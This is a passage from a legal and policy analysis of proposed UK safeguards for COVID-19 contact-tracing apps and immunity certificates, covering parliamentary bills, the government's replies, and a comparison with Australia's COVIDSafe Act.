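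The English rule applied only to services that Edwards called "desirable" and lasted six weeks, so it did not become the permanent internal passport she had feared. It was public and temporary, as clause 5 requires. It is less clear whether the rule was necessary, because vaccination did much less to prevent infection with Omicron than with earlier variants, and vaccinated clubbers could get in without a test.

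The safeguards bill might not have applied to the pass, because it defines an immunity certificate as one showing, among other things, that the holder has had the virus and is now thought to be immune. That definition excludes a pass issued to someone who had been vaccinated and never infected. Edwards and Pietropaoli both treated the bill's test as a model for vaccine passports, but Parliament would have had to widen the definition before anyone could enforce the test against a nightclub.

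## Whether a minister's assurance could replace an Act

These limits would have no legal force unless Parliament enacted them, and the government saw no need to legislate. Data protection law already applied to the app, and ministers had promised that using it would be voluntary. Edwards argued for legislation before the Science and Technology Committee on 28 April 2020, at the hearing where Gould explained why NHSX could manage without it.

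### What promises and code left open

When an MP asked whether the app needed new legislation, Gould answered, "Not at this stage." NHSX was working with the Information Commissioner to comply with existing law, which Gould thought contained enough safeguards. Edwards said she knew of no breach of that law, though she had seen too little detail to judge. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she complained that the debate had "bogged down" in the choice between centralised and decentralised designs and neglected exclusion, discrimination and compulsion. She said the government had repeatedly promised not to compel anyone, "but none of that is in hard law".

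Edwards accepted that a lawyer could piece together some protection from human rights, employment and equality law. But she argued that in an emergency guidance confuses people, governments roll back commitments and police misread the rules. She did not insist on an Act, and suggested that regulations under existing coronavirus or public health legislation might be enough. Those powers may not have been broad enough, because ministers held them to control disease, while a ban on requiring people to have the app protects them from their employers.

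One of Edwards's examples was the Coronavirus Act 2020, which let officials give directions to people who might be infectious and made it an offence to disobey them. She wondered whether a message from the app could count as such a direction. A few days before the Isle of Wight trial, Gould, the head of the unit building the app, said he understood the messages to be advice only but would need to double-check.

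Veale and Lynskey acknowledged in evidence published by UK Parliament that changing the app's design would not have prevented compulsion, because immigration officers or employers could still demand to see the phone.

Nóra Ni Loideain, another contributor to the bill, argued in *Submission to JCHR* (2020) that the app interfered with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the public needed "accessible" and "foreseeable" safeguards within a binding framework. A minister's letter is not binding. The government could reply that the Data Protection Act is, but the two sides would still disagree about whether its general principles told people enough about this app.

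Article 22 of the GDPR allows an automated decision with serious effects only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Veale told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that asking someone to isolate was such a decision and needed a basis in legislation. Open Rights Group noted that NHSX, in its impact assessment, denied that the app was likely to affect people significantly. That denial is hard to accept in the case of a warehouse worker who loses two weeks' wages by isolating, even if she could lawfully have ignored the message. Harris objected that the government was relying on regulations from 2002, which fell far short of what the GDPR requires of an authorising law.

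The safeguards bill solves only part of this problem. Clause 4 confirms that Article 22 applies to contact-tracing apps, but in the translated version no clause authorises their decisions. NHSX would have had to obtain each user's explicit consent or find another law to rely on. Harris proposed a tidier remedy, an Act that would authorise the decisions and attach the safeguards to them.

### The bill's commissioner and tribunal

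Clause 7 creates a commissioner to oversee the whole Act, with deputies and a panel of technology advisers. According to the translation in Edwards, the commissioner must publish a report at least once a month on how well the Act is working and how all the coronavirus legislation, including the Coronavirus Act, is affecting privacy, equality and other human rights. The commissioner can also recommend adding or removing safeguards.

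Complaints go to the General Regulatory Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, which already heard appeals about data protection. The Information Commissioner and the Equality and Human Rights Commission keep their existing powers.

Lynskey told the committee that a separate commissioner was needed because compulsion and discrimination went beyond the Information Commissioner's remit, and because oversight had to happen as problems with the app arose. She suggested the Biometrics Commissioner as a model. Denham replied that the Biometrics Commissioner could not investigate, only make recommendations, whereas her own office had enforcement powers. She also doubted that anyone could set up a new office quickly enough.

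Both of her objections apply to clause 7. The translated text gives the commissioner no power to investigate or issue orders, and it allows the prime minister three months to appoint one. If Parliament had passed the bill in mid-May, the post could have stayed empty until mid-August, two months after NHSX abandoned its first app.

The tribunal would therefore have had to handle enforcement. Clause 7 does not specify what the tribunal could order, so a worker sacked for refusing the app would not have known whether she would get compensation, her job back or only a ruling in her favour. She might also have waited a long time. Open Rights Group reported in May that the tribunal had paused its data protection cases during the pandemic.

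### The committee's bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard Lynskey and Veale on 4 May 2020 and published its report, *Human Rights and the Government's Response to Covid-19*, on 7 May. Harman sent the health secretary a draft bill the same day. The report held that assurances about privacy "do not carry any weight" unless the government puts them into law. It also argued that the Information Commissioner should not be the only body with powers of oversight or sanction, because she had advised on the app's development and her office was not designed to monitor the app's wider effects on rights. Doughty Street Chambers' *An Act for the app* linked the proposed new commissioner's functions to this concern about oversight.

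The text attached to the letter from Harman (2020) is mainly about data:

- **Purposes.** The health secretary, and anyone he authorises by regulations, may use the data only to protect people's health from coronavirus or to control its spread.
- **Oversight.** He must appoint a Digital Contact Tracing Human Rights Commissioner within 28 days, with the Information Commissioner's powers of inspection and a duty to handle complaints.
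- **Security.** The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, must review the system every 28 days.
- **Need.** The health secretary must review every 21 days whether digital tracing is working and publish the result. If he concludes that the data are no longer necessary, he must order everyone to stop using them and delete them.
- **Deletion.** Phones must delete data automatically as soon as practicable, and users can have uploaded data erased on request, which NHSX had told them was impossible.
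- **Offences.** Collecting or processing the data without authority is a crime, and so is re-identifying people from de-identified data. The penalty is a fine.

This commissioner would have been stronger than the one in the safeguards bill and would have taken office sooner. But the bill lets the health secretary, who was responsible for the app, choose who may handle the data and judge whether the programme is still needed. If he or another authorised body used the data for a forbidden purpose, they would break the Act, but the text does not clearly make that an offence.

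The bill is also weaker than the report published alongside it. The report called for phones to delete data every 28 days, a two-year limit on central storage, and explicit bans on sharing data with employers or using them to deny benefits. The bill sets no fixed limits and leaves the health secretary to publish the arrangements for deletion. The committee evidently drafted it in a hurry. It has two clauses numbered 18, and the duty to stop processing refers to purposes in section 3, but section 3 defines a mobile device.

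The largest omission from the committee's bill is protection against private coercion, as no clause stops an employer from demanding that workers use the app. The committee knew about the issue. Its report cites the safeguards bill in a footnote about people without smartphones, and quotes European regulators' view that people who don't use an app should suffer no disadvantage. Under the committee's bill, a firm could make workers install the app, or have a guard look at their screens, without committing the offence of unauthorised processing, though it probably would commit that offence if it copied their warnings into a file.

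The committee's bill has no rules on immunity certificates either, since it covers only data from digital contact tracing. Harman hoped that Parliament would pass it "quickly and consensually", and a narrow bill about data may have had a better chance of that than one that regulated what employers and shops could demand.

Open Rights Group supported legislation but objected to parts of the draft. It argued that a second regulator with the Information Commissioner's powers would compete with her for resources and leave people unsure where to complain. Her office already had trained staff, though it had apparently suspended its audits during the pandemic. The group preferred to make her office do its job by requiring it to review and approve the app's impact assessments and to issue a code of practice.

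It also wanted to remove both offences, because the Data Protection Act already contained very similar ones, with defences for people who had acted reasonably. It thought the National Cyber Security Centre should not review a system it had helped to design.

Veale and Coldicutt signed this response after helping to write the safeguards bill, which also proposed a new commissioner. The two positions are barely compatible. The bill's commissioner would have reported on every kind of right and taken over none of the Information Commissioner's powers, so there would have been less duplication.

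### The government's replies

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, wrote to Harman on 5 May with assurances about privacy and said he did not consider legislation necessary. She replied two days later that the existing law was "an unsatisfactory mishmash" of the GDPR, the 2018 Act, the European Convention and court decisions. In an article for PoliticsHome, Harman wrote that "a ministerial letter never protected anyone from anything" and that the government had no reason to object to putting its assurances into law. She did not want to delay the app, and her committee noted how quickly Parliament had granted sweeping powers in the Coronavirus Act, which suggested it could also act quickly to limit them.

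On 21 May, Hancock (2020) refused to introduce new legislation. He had "every confidence" that the app complied with the law, and he was "firmly of the view" that existing legislation, particularly the Data Protection Act and the Human Rights Act, provided the necessary powers, duties and protections. He said that using the app was voluntary and that the government would make sure users understood what happened to their data. The Information Commissioner, the National Cyber Security Centre and the ethics board would continue to scrutinise the app. He also said that the wider NHS Test and Trace programme, under Dido Harding, had "rigorous governance", with named officials responsible for each part and data protection built into the design.

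This reply to the committee's bill has some force. Both Acts bind the health service and courts enforce them, so a user whose data NHSX misused would not have had to rely on Hancock's word. The committee overstated its case in suggesting that his assurances were worthless without a new law. But the Human Rights Act directly binds only public bodies, and the ethics board could not give orders to anyone. Nothing on Hancock's list would have stopped a private employer from insisting on the app. He also gave no reason against legislating, such as cost or delay, except to say it was unnecessary.

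His confidence in the wider programme proved misplaced. Test and Trace launched in England a week later without the impact assessment that the GDPR requires, as the government admitted in July after campaigners threatened to sue. The law had not prevented the failure, but it gave the campaigners a legal duty to enforce, which a promise would not have done.

In case the government refused, Harman sought permission to introduce the text as a private member's bill, meaning one from an MP outside the government (Computer Weekly, *Harman seeks to bring private member's bill over contact tracing*, 2020). Such bills rarely pass without ministers' help, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Rees-Mogg (2020), the Leader of the House of Commons, replied on 28 May. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps* reports that he rejected the proposals based on Hancock's assurance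 that existing law was sufficient. Harman wanted Parliament to debate whether that assurance was sufficient. On 29 May, the committee wrote to Hancock again about protections for digital contact tracing, in *Letter (and table) to Rt Hon Matt Hancock* (2020).

On 18 June the government dropped the centralised app. University College London partly credits pressure from Veale and others. It is hard to tell how much that pressure mattered, because the app's trouble with locked iPhones was a practical reason to switch regardless of ministers' views on privacy. The new design weakened the case for the committee's bill, because there would no longer be a central record of contacts to regulate. It barely affected the case for the safeguards bill, since an employer could still demand to see a worker's phone.

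The committee welcomed the change in a report of 21 September but again asked for legislation, this time to cover manual tracing too, because human tracers collected data that were arguably more sensitive than the app's. The government replied in December, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *The Government’s Response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights Report* (2020). It agreed that privacy was important but felt there were "sufficient measures in place for this not to require legislation". It had published the app's impact assessment and privacy notice, and it said the app was "completely anonymous" and held no personal data.

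That description is hard to reconcile with the impact assessment, which the GDPR requires only for personal data. The response disclosed that the manual tracing service would keep records for eight years on people who tested positive and for five years on their contacts. It defended the five years as long enough to study how the disease had spread. These periods may be reasonable, but officials chose them without a vote in Parliament.

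Hancock's refusal and the December response on contact tracing were both replies to the committee, and neither mentions the safeguards bill. The nearest thing to a reply to Edwards came at the April hearing, when Gould said, just before she described her bill, that existing law was enough. Weinberg had urged the government to adopt a version of the bill.

### Australia's Act and the COVIDSafe app

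Australia's government released a tracing app, COVIDSafe, on 26 April 2020, along with a Determination, a binding order under the country's Biosecurity Act (Graham Greenleaf and Katharine Kemp, quoted in barnoldlaw's *COVIDapp*, 2020). Australians therefore had legal protection from the first day, but it was fragile because the health minister could amend the order at any time, a problem Bacina had raised in *COVIDSafe app draft law updated* (2020). The government published a draft bill about a week later, and it became law on 15 May. Harman's committee had thought Britain could pass an Act in a similar time.

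The Act amended Australia's Privacy Act. *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia* lists its main offences: using or disclosing app data without permission, uploading data without consent, keeping or disclosing uploaded data outside Australia, decrypting the data, and requiring anyone to take part. The offence about data abroad addressed critics' worry that the US government might demand access, since an American company, Amazon Web Services, hosted the central store.

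Under the Act, misusing the data was punishable by up to five years in prison, compared with a fine under the committee's bill. *Enforcement of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Apps* notes that the Act also included a sunset condition for the whole system.

Australia's ban on coercion, section 94H, is stricter on employers and shopkeepers than the safeguards bill. Clause 3 of the bill would have let a firm argue that requiring the app was necessary and proportionate, and left the worker to complain to a tribunal. In Australia, requiring it was a crime. Open Rights Group offered both provisions to the British committee as models. The Australian rule is clearer for workers, but it makes no exception for a GP's waiting room, where Edwards thought a requirement might be justified.

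Without better evidence that Australia borrowed from Edwards, it is safer to treat the two similar texts as separate responses to the same problem. Borrowing was possible, since her first version was public 13 days before the Determination. But the Australian bill had an obvious domestic source in the Determination. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Legislative protection against mandating use of the COVIDSafe app* (2020) quotes the bill's aim, which was to "enshrine the determination’s privacy protections in primary legislation". The government's privacy assessment had also warned that workplaces and businesses might press people to use the app. University College London, which had good reason to publicise the influence of Edwards's bill, mentions only British examples of it.

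COVIDSafe is also a rough test of whether legal protection makes an app useful. Almost five million of Australia's about 25 million people downloaded it before the Act passed, so the Act cannot explain that early uptake, although the Determination might have helped. The app then achieved very little. When the health minister Mark Butler shut it down in August 2022, he said it had cost more than A$21 million and found only two infected people whom manual tracers had missed.

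England and Wales had no such Act, and Wymant and colleagues estimated that the second app used there averted hundreds of thousands of cases. The comparison is partly unfair to Australia, which had few infections for much of 2020 and whose manual tracers could keep up. Still, Australia's law could stop employers from forcing workers to use the app but could not make the app detect their contacts.
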